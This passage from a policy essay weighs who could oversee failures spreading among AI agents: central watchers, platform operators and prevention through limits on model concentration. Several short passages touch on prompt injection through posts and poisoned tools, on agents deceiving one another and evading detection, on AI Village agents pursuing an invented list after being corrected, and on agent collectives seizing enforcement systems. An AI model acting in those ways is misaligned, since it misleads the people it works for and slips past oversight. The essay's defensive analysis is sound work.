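|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Central AI Risk Function | AI risks across the economy | Contributions from departments, regulators and experts | None under any AI-specific law |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Capabilities and risks of advanced models | Access agreed with developers | None under any AI-specific law |
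| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Systemic risks from each model | Developers' tests and serious-incident reports | Developers have a legal duty to test and report |
| Mehta's clearinghouse | Risks that build up across frontier labs | Standardised reports, voluntary at first | None in the pilot; binding controls if legislators agree |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Geopolitical stability | Expertise pooled by governments and companies | Coordination only |

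The British risk function has the broadest remit of the bodies that exist, but it cannot compel companies to give it information. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate confirmed that Britain had no AI-specific legislation, although the government had announced a year earlier that it intended to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. The EU's rules require reports, but only from developers.

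The most important power a watcher could have is the power to demand information. Without data, a watcher with a broad mandate could only list concerns. If it could demand data but not give orders, it would avoid conflicts with sector regulators but lose time persuading one of them to act.

### Expertise and capture

A central team may not understand what it sees. If thousands of household agents started charging cars at two in the morning, an analyst might suspect correlated behaviour where an energy regulator would recognise a cheap night tariff. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Supporters can reply that the central team could notice odd behaviour across several sectors and specialists could explain it. Mehta's working groups offer a model for this cooperation, though he organises them by type of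 threat.

Another objection is capture, in which an industry gains influence over the body that oversees it. The risk is high with so few frontier labs, because the body would hire from them and depend on their explanations. Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join a lab, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check what the labs say.

Mehta also considers the danger that a government might use the clearinghouse to spy on labs, demand backdoors or punish companies it disliked. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data, an oversight board, appeals to the courts and a mandate that legislators must renew periodically. The clearinghouse would also avoid collecting user data and commercially sensitive internal information. That last restriction could make it harder to spot failures between systems, because companies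 often consider the list of suppliers and customers they depend on commercially sensitive.

### Whether the numbers would mean anything

Labs would have an incentive to improve their scores without becoming safer, which Mehta considers the most important structural weakness. Banks have done the same, using favourable assumptions in their own models to make their assets look less risky. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own model therefore cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. Mehta suggests using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, publishing both the lab's score and the standard one, and requiring independent audits.

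These remedies work in banking partly because auditors can check a balance sheet. There is no comparable record of AI capability, and no market continually reprices a lab's risk. AI also changes within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. Mehta accepts all this, along with the criticism that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance, and proposes treating the measures as a first attempt that exercises could prove wrong. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a good score on such provisional measures would be a poor reason to relax controls on a model.

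The objection applies much less to mapping dependencies. The number of hospitals that rely on a particular model is a matter of fact, and a false count is fairly easy to expose. A watcher could therefore start by counting dependencies and wait to score alignment until researchers know how to measure it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a more basic criticism that better measurement would not resolve. It argues that no amount of monitoring can replace structural prevention.

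### Legal authority

Neither American agency in Mehta's design can require labs to report AI incidents. The US government has also moved away from this kind of oversight. It revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety and in 2025 directed CAISI towards standards and innovation. Mehta would therefore start with a voluntary pilot whose reporting format legislators could later make compulsory. The Basel Committee is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because it sets banking standards without being a global regulator and leaves each country's supervisor to apply them.

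But those supervisors already had legal power over banks when they adopted the Basel rules. A voluntary AI scheme would collect the least information about the companies that stayed out, and Mehta assumes that the major labs will comply. Until legislators give it similar power, a central watcher would depend on the goodwill of the companies that build and run the models.

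## The case for the operators of shared infrastructure

Supporters of this approach want the companies that run marketplaces, AI models, protocols and registries to watch for these failures. Marketplace operators and model providers already hold much of the information that a central watcher would have to request. A marketplace's operator has a record of every order that agents place there, and a model provider can search the requests that agents send to its model. Either can block an agent within seconds. The companies' software could react while a failure was still spreading, before any regulator had heard of it.

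*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) shows how a model provider can use its own records to trace an unknown agent to its owner. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase in text that the agent will read. The provider then searches its records for the phrase and finds whose agent read it, even if the owner never registered the agent. In tests on real agents, detection was nearly perfect when owners were not trying to hide. For owners who filter or reword what their agents read, another version relies on meaning rather than exact words, and owners can remove this signal only by making the agent worse at its job.

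*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives the fullest account of what operators could do. It examines who could act on each kind of failure and concludes that nobody could act on several of them. It does not recommend a policy.

### From full control to none

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

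| Tier | Who can see a failure between agents | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations share rules and a platform | The platform's operator; each member sees only its own agents | The operator, across the platform; each member, for its own agents |
| Open environments with no common authority | Nobody sees the whole | Each organisation can withdraw its own agents, but nobody can halt the rest |

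Even an operator with full control may not stop a failure quickly. In mid-2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file named after the list, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Although people repeatedly told them there was no list, four agents searched for it for four days until somebody stepped in.

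An organisation can also lose full control of a system without noticing. If an insurer builds a claims assistant for human customers and a customer connects an agent to it, part of the system now belongs to someone else.

Organisations that share rules sign an agreement, and their agents use common infrastructure. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of a report it commissioned, compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two regulators and two air traffic control systems work within one framework.

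Operators are most useful in this tier. Suppose several retailers' agents set prices in one online marketplace. The agents match each other's price cuts but often don't undercut a rival that raises its price, so they all settle above the competitive price without exchanging a message. A retailer that examined its own agent might find only a sensible response to the market. The operator could compare all the prices, notice that they rise together and suspend the agents. Simpler software has already produced this pattern. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

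An operator could also slow a feedback loop. If household agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, that supplier may raise its price, and the agents will all leave for the next one. The operator could damp this cycle by requiring a delay between each agent's decision and the switch. So far this is mostly hypothetical for AI agents, because the companies that Gradient Institute consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose.

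Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how little anyone can be sure of in an open environment. It had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. In 72 hours, another team found 506 attempts to slip instructions to agents reading posts. Moltbook had an operator, but the site let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after an organisation had checked it.

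An organisation can protect itself on shared infrastructure by restricting its agents' tools and treating every unknown party as hostile, but these measures don't stop a failure from spreading among everyone else.

### Mapping who deals with whom

The operator of a platform can draw an interaction graph, a map of which agents affect which. Its nodes are agents, and its edges are links between them, such as messages, payments, delegated tasks or files that one agent writes and another reads. The operator can give busier edges more weight and keep updating the graph to see how it changes.

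Suppose 1,000 agents use a marketplace and each deals with ten others. That makes 5,000 links out of 499,500 possible pairs, or about 1%, so 20 agents chosen at random would have about two links among their 190 possible pairs. If the operator finds 20 agents with 150 links among themselves, it has found a concentration. They might be one firm's agents doing ordinary work or supposed rivals in constant contact, and somebody would have to look more closely to tell. A concentration can also form around a single agent. If 400 agents take their stock figures from one agent, an error in those figures could start a large cascade.

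In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many specialised agents that pass work to one another. No single agent would have this ability, so tests of single agents would miss it. The researchers therefore want to monitor for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, especially any that gather resources while suddenly getting better at solving problems. A map of these exchanges would be useful even to someone who doubts this scenario, because it would also reveal dependencies and collusion.

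Checks on individual agents and pairs are not enough. If A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, each payment looks ordinary, and only the loop suggests that the three are faking trade. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs an architecture for economies of agents, acknowledges that its own design has this weakness because it monitors agents and pairs but does not analyse the whole graph.

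A platform operator can graph the interactions between agents because those interactions pass through its systems. When agents interact in the open, no platform sits between them. Suppose an operator hosts a random 30% of all agents and records only the interactions among them. It would see 9% of the links (0.3 × 0.3) and less than 3% of the three-way loops. Reid and colleagues say that methods for working from partial views, or for combining data from volunteers, are at an early stage. To combine their graphs, operators would also need to know when two nodes represented the same agent.

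### An identity that other platforms recognise

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task of identifying agents into parts. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. The link can stay confidential until somebody has a legitimate need to know it. Certification provides assurance about some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID labels one running copy of an agent and can include the identity and certification information. Without these, an agent that one operator bans can return under a new name, or pose as many different customers to endorse itself.

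Reid and colleagues compare the gap to one the web has closed. A website needs a certificate to prove to browsers that it controls its address. Let's Encrypt, which issues these certificates automatically and for free, helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. The technical standards for agent credentials are also mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. A commercial operator has no incentive to identify agents it does not control.

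Checking AI agents is harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt suggests. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can test in seconds. Confirming that a company has authorised an agent to spend £10,000 is harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses decentralised identifiers, a standard for identities that do not depend on any one platform. These identifiers do not verify that an agent has legal authority to act, or that nobody has modified it since it received its credentials.

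Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. Unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check the credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead. A thief may still have hours to use a stolen credential that lasts a day, but if credentials last only five minutes, an agent that runs for months must renew its own 288 times a day.

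Progress on standards is uneven. *AI Identity* (2026) judged authentication, which confirms an agent's identity, to be the most mature part. OAuth, the most common protocol for permissions, works well when a person delegates a task to one agent, but it cannot follow the task when a retailer's agent passes it to a supplier's agent, which passes it to a courier's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a research proposal for part of this problem. VERA maps the chains of permission so that cancelling one customer's link to the courier's agent does not cut off other customers with valid permission.

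Meanwhile, companies are issuing their own identifiers. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), each platform uses its own format, so three operators could record one agent as three different agents. Payment companies may have a better chance of agreeing on one format, because a purchase already passes through several firms. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a user's signed permission to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. But these would identify only agents that spend money, so an agent that supplied a wrong stock figure would go unrecorded.

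Official work has not got much further. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Its questions were mainly about agents inside a single enterprise. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses, and the demonstration project meant to follow it is still only planned.

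### Halting a failure that has left the platform

An operator has several ways to stop a failure on a single platform. Chan and colleagues propose that online services give agents a separate entrance, called an agent channel. If malicious instructions started to copy themselves from agent to agent, the operator could close that channel without affecting human customers. Tomašev and colleagues propose that operators respond in stages. Operators might first raise the price of each interaction or limit how often the busiest agents could act, and pause all inessential activity only if necessary. They would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

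Suppose three companies' registries all list the same poisoned tool, and agents at hundreds of businesses use it. Two of the companies remove the tool by noon, but the third does not hear of the problem until the next day. Until then, agents that use the third registry can carry the malicious instructions back to the other two platforms.

Reid and colleagues observe that most parts of a solution already exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and emergency response teams coordinate against cyber attacks. But no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on a halt that works across platforms. They would have to decide on a common signal, who may send it, and how to restart.

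It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. Suppose that halting a group of agents for an hour would cost their owners £1 million, and that an alarm has a one-in-ten chance of signalling the start of a cascade that would do £50 million of damage. The expected damage is £5 million, so the operator should halt the agents. But if the operator had to compensate the owners for the halt and would bear only 5% of the damage from a cascade, it would do better to wait. Halting would cost it £1 million, compared with an expected £250,000 for waiting.

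A law that protected operators who halted in good faith would change that calculation. Complete immunity would go too far, because an operator could freeze a rival's agents and claim it was a precaution. The law could instead limit protection to halts that met criteria set in advance. An outside body could hold the secret triggers and check after a halt whether the operator had followed them.

### Competition and profit

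Even with legal protection, an operator may not want to act. In the marketplace where the pricing agents had settled on high prices, an operator charging a 10% commission would earn £5 on a £50 sale and £6 on a £60 sale. If the higher price reduces the number of sales by less than a sixth, the operator makes more money by leaving the agents alone.

Chan and colleagues think AI companies might hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the companies money, such as purchases. They see a precedent in social media, where the major companies have not given users fine control over sensational content, which attracts attention and advertising.

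Competition makes this worse. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so a careful operator may lose customers to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. But certification has a poor precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

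Even a willing operator would miss a lot. A company that deploys one agent cannot observe how that agent's messages affect somebody else's agent, and a model provider would not see what an outage did inside a hospital. In a common-cause failure, the operator may also be responsible. If its own update had disconnected thousands of agents, it would probably notice first, but it would also have the most to lose from a full account.

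Shared infrastructure also concentrates power. Tomašev and colleagues, whose employer runs models and created a widely used protocol for agents, warn that powerful people or a collective of agents might take control of enforcement systems and disable them or use them as a weapon. A universal issuer of identities would also be a new shared component, and if it failed, agents everywhere might be unable to prove who they were.

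### Public money and compulsory interfaces

Supporters can answer some of these objections without moving the job elsewhere. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise an identity system for agents, though none has taken this on. Public money would suit the task because everyone would benefit from the system and no operator could recover its cost. It would also remove the temptation that comes with charging applicants, but it would not make a marketplace take steps that reduce its own commission.

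Governments could require operators to provide certain interfaces. A law might require every large platform to recognise credentials from other platforms, accept a common halt signal and report its dependencies and incidents in a standard format. Operators would still run the systems, but they could not leave these functions out. US consumer finance law, which Chan and colleagues mention, is a partial precedent. It gives cardholders the right to dispute fraudulent transactions, so card companies must have a way to reverse them.

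Outsiders could then use the same interfaces. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the authority to monitor markets of agents, investigate incidents and intervene. This is a good answer to the conflict of interest, but it concedes part of the case for operators, because a sector regulator or a central body would have to write the law, receive the reports and decide when to overrule an operator. Operators would keep the work that has to happen in seconds.

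Some agents would remain out of reach. Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own computer, where no model provider keeps a record of what it does. Chan and colleagues propose that the people and agents who deal with such an agent should report incidents, but they may have little to report if it has no ID.

A separate entrance for agents would help, provided they used it. Chan and colleagues proposed the idea in 2025 and warned that the chance to establish it might not last, since agents still struggled with websites designed for people but could soon learn to use them. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues warned that an undeclared agent could come in through the human entrance, and that capable agents were increasingly defeating the tests meant to keep them out.

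## The case that watching is not enough

Regulators, a central body and platform operators would all watch what AI agents do and step in when something goes wrong. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that no amount of watching can remove the most dangerous part of the risk. They worry most about a common-cause failure in a foundation model that many agents share, because some of the harm may be permanent by the time anyone notices. They want somebody to limit dependence on any single model before a failure occurs. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary.

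Nagaraj and Lee start from the capital that banks hold against losses. This capital works because new money can replace lost money, but no reserve can make a leaked medical record secret again. For harm of that kind, they think the only real protection is to make the harmful action impossible.

They accept that monitoring, if it is fast enough, works well against harm that people can undo. In one of their examples, monitors that check a trading agent ten times a second need about 3.5 seconds to recognise that the agent is drifting towards its borrowing limit, which it would reach after 20 seconds. By the same calculation, monitors that checked every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

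### Why adding agents does not spread the risk

An insurer with many customers can predict its total claims fairly well, because one customer's bad luck usually has nothing to do with another's. The same would be true of AI agents if they failed independently. Suppose the harm from each agent varies with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two agents is r. The variance of the average harm across n agents is then:

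s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. With s = 1, r = 0.2 and 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 0.46, compared with 0.10 if the agents were independent. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.45. The hundred agents spread risk about as well as five independent ones would, and at this correlation no number of agents can do better than five independent ones.

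Nagaraj and Lee apply this formula to the errors of monitors, which weakens the case for solving the problem with more monitoring. If five monitors read the same activity log, a forged entry misleads all five. A hundred AI monitors built on one model would likewise share that model's blind spots.

Nagaraj and Lee model the harm that agents cause by including a common shock, such as a bad update, that occasionally hits every agent. In their illustration, ordinary faults cause an average harm of 0.15 per agent, and a shock with a 3% chance adds 1 to every agent's harm, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18. But supervisors care most about bad outcomes, so they look at the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases, which brings the average to 0.75 (0.15 + 0.6) however many agents there are. Without the shock, this average would fall towards 0.15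 as the number of agents grew.

They also simulated customer-service agents and estimated how large a reserve each would need against recoverable losses. A single agent needed $2,245. The reserve per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 ran on one model. All these numbers are illustrative, but the general result requires only a shock that reaches every agent, and such a shock is easy to imagine when they share a model.

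### Faults that spread from agent to agent

As with a feedback loop, whether a cascade dies out depends mostly on one number: how many further failures each failure causes on average.

If each agent feeds five others and a fault passes along each link with probability 0.25, each failure causes 1.25 more on average. With three links, it causes 0.75 more, and the expected total, including the original failure, is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4.

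If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, the sum has no limit and the fault can spread until it runs out of agents to reach, though it may die out early by luck. If the links are random, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS) and β is the average number of further failures per failure. For β = 1.25, S is about 37%, which is also the chance that a random first failure starts such an outbreak. Among 10,000 agents, cutting the links from five to three therefore replaces a 37% chance of about 3,700 failures with an expected total of four.

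This result is much more hopeful than the one about shared models, because a fairly modest design change can prevent a wide outbreak. It also suggests why a watcher might not see an outbreak coming. Two very large networks, one with β = 0.95 and one with β = 1.05, would look similar from day to day, but only the second could have an outbreak that reached a sizeable share of the network.

Real networks are unlikely to have random links. Some agents, such as one that supplies stock figures to hundreds of others, have far more links than average. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the shape of the network, but they expect one to exist whatever the shape.

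### Events that leave no time to react

Their boldest result concerns irreversible events. Suppose such an event arrives at random at a constant rate Λ per year. The probability of at least one in T years is:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 2% a year, the probability over ten years is about 18%. The formula has no term for the number of monitors, how often they check, what triggers an alarm or what they may do afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that nothing a watcher does while the agents are running, which they call a runtime policy, can lower the probability. Taking dangerous powers away from the agents beforehand could lower it. If that cut the rate to 0.2% a year, the ten-year probability would fall to about 2%.

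The conclusion depends almost entirely on assuming that the event takes no time and that monitoring and intervention do not affect its rate. An alarm that sounds only when the event happens is then too late. Nagaraj and Lee openly present the result as a consequence of these assumptions. Their simulation cannot test them, because the program sets the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitors.

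For some actions, an alert may come too late. Once an oversized order has traded, an alert cannot cancel it, so trading firms put a hard limit on order size at the gateway to the exchange. Companies similarly withhold the passwords to live databases from coding agents.

The argument is less convincing when there are warning signs. An agent that has read malicious instructions might behave oddly for several minutes before it does anything irreversible, and a monitor could switch it off in that time. Nagaraj and Lee allow the rate of catastrophes to rise while an agent is misbehaving, but they assume that no intervention can end the misbehaviour, so they rule out what a good monitor would try to do.

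A person might also review the action before the agent carries it out. In their analysis of a single agent, Nagaraj and Lee accept that if review blocks a share q of catastrophic actions, the minimum harm they calculate falls in proportion to 1 − q. Their example is a customer-service agent that can send irreversible transfers of $50,000 or more. In the worst 1% of sessions, these transfers cause an average loss of about $148,000, while the limit is $2,500. Review would therefore have to block just over 98% of the transfers to meet the limit.

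That standard is demanding but perhaps not impossible to meet. In another of their simulations, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine but cannot examine everything, and about 660 catastrophic transfers still get through per million sessions. This supports a weaker version of the practical argument, that review can prevent most irreversible harm but the remainder may still be unacceptable at large volumes.

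### What would have to change

The simplest of the policies that follow is to prevent agents from taking irreversible actions. A bank could let an agent prepare a large transfer but have a separate system authorise and send it. A firm can do this on its own, and it protects against faults of any origin, including those nobody has thought of.

Firms can also reduce the share of agents that a common shock reaches, for example by releasing an update to a few agents first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This doesn't require anyone to change AI models. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, halving the share of agents reached lowers the harm from a shock by as much as halving the chance that an affected agent does something irreversible.

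Segmentation divides agents into groups that cannot pass faults to one another. An outbreak that would have reached 3,700 of 10,000 agents would stop at about 370 if the agents were split into ten sealed groups of equal size. Segmentation protects less against an attacker, who could start an outbreak in every group, especially if the groups share login credentials.

Agents can also persuade one another. A compromised agent might ask another for a file in a request worded to look authorised. Suppose each failure causes on average 0.8 more through shared tools and passwords, which is too few to sustain an outbreak on its own, and another 0.4 through persuasion. The total is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents, assuming that a persuaded agent goes on to spread the fault in both ways. A company would therefore have to limit which agents can message which others, as well as separating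 their tools and passwords.

The most ambitious policy is to limit how many agents depend on one model. Suppose agents on the same model have a correlation of r = 0.2 and agents on different models fail independently. The variance of the average harm is then s²[rH + (1 − r)/n], where s² is the variance of the harm from one agent, n is the number of agents, and H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each model's share of agents. Economists use the same index to measure market concentration.

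| How 100 agents divide among models | H | Standard deviation of average harm |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 70 on one model, 10 on each of three others | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 25 on each of four models | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Each on its own model | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Even a loose cap would be useful. Moving 30 of the 100 agents off the dominant model brings more than half the improvement of an equal split among four models.

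### Who would have to impose it

Companies are unlikely to secure their agents well enough voluntarily. A firm that secures its agents pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to the firms its agents would otherwise have harmed. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each firm protects itself only against the failures that come back to it and ignores those it passes on. In their simulation of 200 firms with about six links each, a compulsory minimum level of prevention lowered expected harm by 39%.

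Better coordination would not solve this problem, because in the model a firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. This weakens the case for voluntary guidance such as the Financial Stability Board's twelve practices. It also suggests regulators should base a firm's obligations on how many others its failure could reach, directly and indirectly. A small company whose agent supplies data to forty banks might need stricter rules than a large bank that supplies data to nobody.

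For shared models, Nagaraj and Lee propose caps on concentration and a surcharge that rises with it, similar to the extra capital that regulators require of the largest global banks. They also propose that financial authorities designate some model providers as critical suppliers. The surcharge is meant partly to address the fact that each new user makes a shared model a more attractive target. In their illustration, a profit-seeking attacker prefers to attack the shared model once 36 agents depend on it, and an attacker who mainly wants disruption prefers to once five do.

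A surcharge would probably be easier to run than a cap. Under a cap, somebody would have to decide which hospital or bank could not use a model that had reached its limit. A surcharge would let those who valued the model most keep using it, but it would favour rich users, and a regulator would have to guess how high to set it.

Requiring every firm to have two suppliers would be simpler still but would not have the same effect, because forty banks could all choose the same two models. If one model failed, all forty would switch to the other at once, which might overload it.

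A financial regulator could impose these rules only within finance, but the problem is wider. Reed and colleagues foresee agents converging on the same decisions about when to collect or share personal data, and content-monitoring systems converging on the same mistaken view of what people may say. A limit covering the whole economy would need legislation and an existing or new authority to enforce it.

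There is little sign of official enthusiasm in the United States for caps on concentration. Michelle Bowman, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, said in a May 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, that supervisory guidance should not hinder banks' access to innovation. She stressed that banks should have the flexibility to manage AI in ways that suit their business. She left open what supervisors should expect of banks that buy AI tools from vendors. Her position would allow some limits on concentration, but it falls far short of the caps that two Federal Reserve economists favour.

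### Delays need a watcher

Many irreversible actions could be made reversible for a while. A bank can hold a large payment for an hour, and a database can keep deleted records for 30 days. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result does not fully apply when there is a delay between starting an action and completing it. The further this delay exceeds the time a watcher needs to detect a problem and respond, the more the risk resembles the kind that monitoring can control.

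They classify such delays as prevention because somebody has to build them in beforehand. That is fair, but a delay alone prevents nothing. If nobody examines the payment during the hour, the money leaves an hour later. The policy needs both a structural change and a watcher, so it doesn't support choosing one over the other in general.

The case against monitoring for deliberate attacks is also weaker than it looks. Nagaraj and Lee argue that better detection drives attackers towards undetectable methods. In their illustration, the share of effort spent on these methods rises from 14% to almost 100% as spending on detection increases. They also derive a point beyond which the best budget for detection is zero. But they assume that the attacker's total effort is fixed. Some attackers would give up if the easy methods stopped working, and undetectable methods may be much harder to develop,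 so it would be reckless to cut a detection budget because of this model.

### What variety costs

Using several models means sending some decisions to a less accurate one, a drawback that the mathematics of correlation doesn't include. Suppose the hospitals in a region make a million triage decisions a year with a model that gets 2% of them wrong, and the next-best model would get 3% wrong. Moving half the decisions to the second model would add 5,000 errors a year.

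Variety would not offset this by reducing the average harm from bad updates. If each of the two models were as likely to receive a bad update as a single shared model, there would be twice as many bad updates, each affecting half as many patients. But all the hospitals would be much less likely to fail on the same day. This matters a great deal if patients can normally go to a neighbouring hospital, and very little if each failure does the same damage whether or not others happen at the same time. The case for a cap is therefore strong for emergency care or payments, and weak for software that drafts marketing emails.

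Smaller developers might also be slower to fix security flaws, so a rule that pushed users towards them could replace one large risk with several moderate ones. Spreading users across companies would help less if the companies' models tended to make the same mistakes.

Nagaraj and Lee themselves show that using different AI models would not necessarily stop agents from reacting to one another. In one version of their model, no two agents share anything, but each copies 10% of the others' behaviour in normal times and 60% in a crisis. Even in a very large group, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases is then 0.29, compared with an expected harm of 0.17. This resembles the bank run that Barr described. Separating the agents into groups that face independent conditions would help, but a crisis that affects the whole market would reach every group.

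Nobody has tested whether agents copy one another more in a crisis. Researchers could do so fairly easily by repeating existing herding experiments with less time for each decision or with conflicting information. The results would show how much a policy of using different models could achieve.

### Counting dependence

Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the theory, not by estimating them from real systems, and they describe estimation as the central unsolved problem. The most important number, the chance of a shock that hits everyone, is also the hardest to estimate, since there may have been only one such event or none. A regulator can therefore use their results to see which policies would reduce the risk, but not to decide whether to cap a model's share at 30% or 60%.

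The causes are also difficult to separate. If thousands of agents fail in the same week, they might share a faulty model, have passed a fault along, or have reacted to each other. The total number of failures would look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A faulty shared model calls for other models, a fault that spreads calls for fewer links between agents, and a chain of reactions calls for separate groups or less deferential agents. Telling the causes apart would take experiments, such as changing which agents can exchange messages and comparing what happens.

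Any limit would also require somebody to measure dependence. A bank might buy a fraud detector, a customer-service agent and a coding assistant from three vendors without knowing that all three run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee propose that each organisation keep a register of its agents that records the models, tools and credentials they share. They also suggest comparing two estimates of total risk, one built from the register and the other from observed incidents. A persistent gap would suggest the register had missed something, such as a common supplier.

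Tracking the share of agents that run on a given model is still watching, but it is slower and easier than detecting failures as they happen. A fault can spread in seconds, while that share probably changes over months, so an official with a reliable register could update the figures every quarter. Like any central watcher, though, the official would need the power to demand the figures from both vendors and their customers.

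## Can one sector's overseer see a failure that starts in another? The record of power grids

Power grids offer unusually good evidence on this question because automatic equipment in other industries responds to the grid within a fraction of a second, the grid responds in turn, and engineers record the results precisely. AI agents had no known part in the failures in Virginia, Texas and Italy. The equipment followed much simpler rules than an AI agent would, but the people who set one organisation's rules often knew little about another's.

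Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Their owners design them to keep running when the power supply falters. In July 2024 they did so, and this caused a problem for everyone else on the grid.

### Three dips in a minute

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit, or fault. Voltage in the surrounding area falls while a fault lasts, so protective equipment disconnected the line almost at once. Because many faults are brief, as when a branch brushes a wire, utilities set lines to reconnect automatically and to disconnect again if the fault is still there.

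This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, counts six dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and voltage fell to 25% to 40% of normal. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes mandatory standards for the grid, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve.

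Data centres have batteries that take over during a dip, and they usually return to grid power moments later. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres and none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment.

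Each rule made sense by itself, but the combination caused the failure. Three dips in a minute are a reasonable sign of trouble with the power supply, and reconnecting a line automatically prevents many needless power cuts. If each round of attempts to reconnect had come more than a minute after the last, a typical counter would never have counted more than two dips.

When demand drops suddenly, power stations keep generating, and the surplus speeds up their generators. This raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. Either change can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. In this case, frequency peaked at a harmless 60.047 hertz and operators brought the voltage down. But although they had long planned for the sudden failure of a large power station, they had not anticipated so many customers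 disconnecting at once.

### The larger transfer of July 2026

A similar event in February 2025 removed about 1,500 MW in the same part of Virginia. A third, much larger event began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on another line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a preliminary timeline from PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, and Dominion Energy, the local utility.

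| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnected, reconnected at once and disconnected again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line tried again and disconnected |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres using 2,970 MW left the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end made a last attempt, then stayed disconnected |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres using another 1,099 MW left |

PJM says the first wave caused the second. When the first group of data centres switched to backup power, voltage rose so much that others switched too. On this account, the data centres in the first wave all responded to the same disturbance, while the second wave was a cascade. The line's last attempts to reconnect may also have contributed, since they came only seconds before the second wave and could have caused new voltage dips.

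It is also unclear how much of the first wave came from counters. PJM thought the likely cause was the data centres' limited ability to "ride through" abnormal voltage, or stay connected until it passes. The timing would fit a counter that responds to three dips, since several attempts on the line had failed by then, but does not prove that counters were responsible.

Published figures for the loss range from roughly 3,000 MW, in *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), to 4,069 MW. The figures other than Henry's measure different things.

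| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
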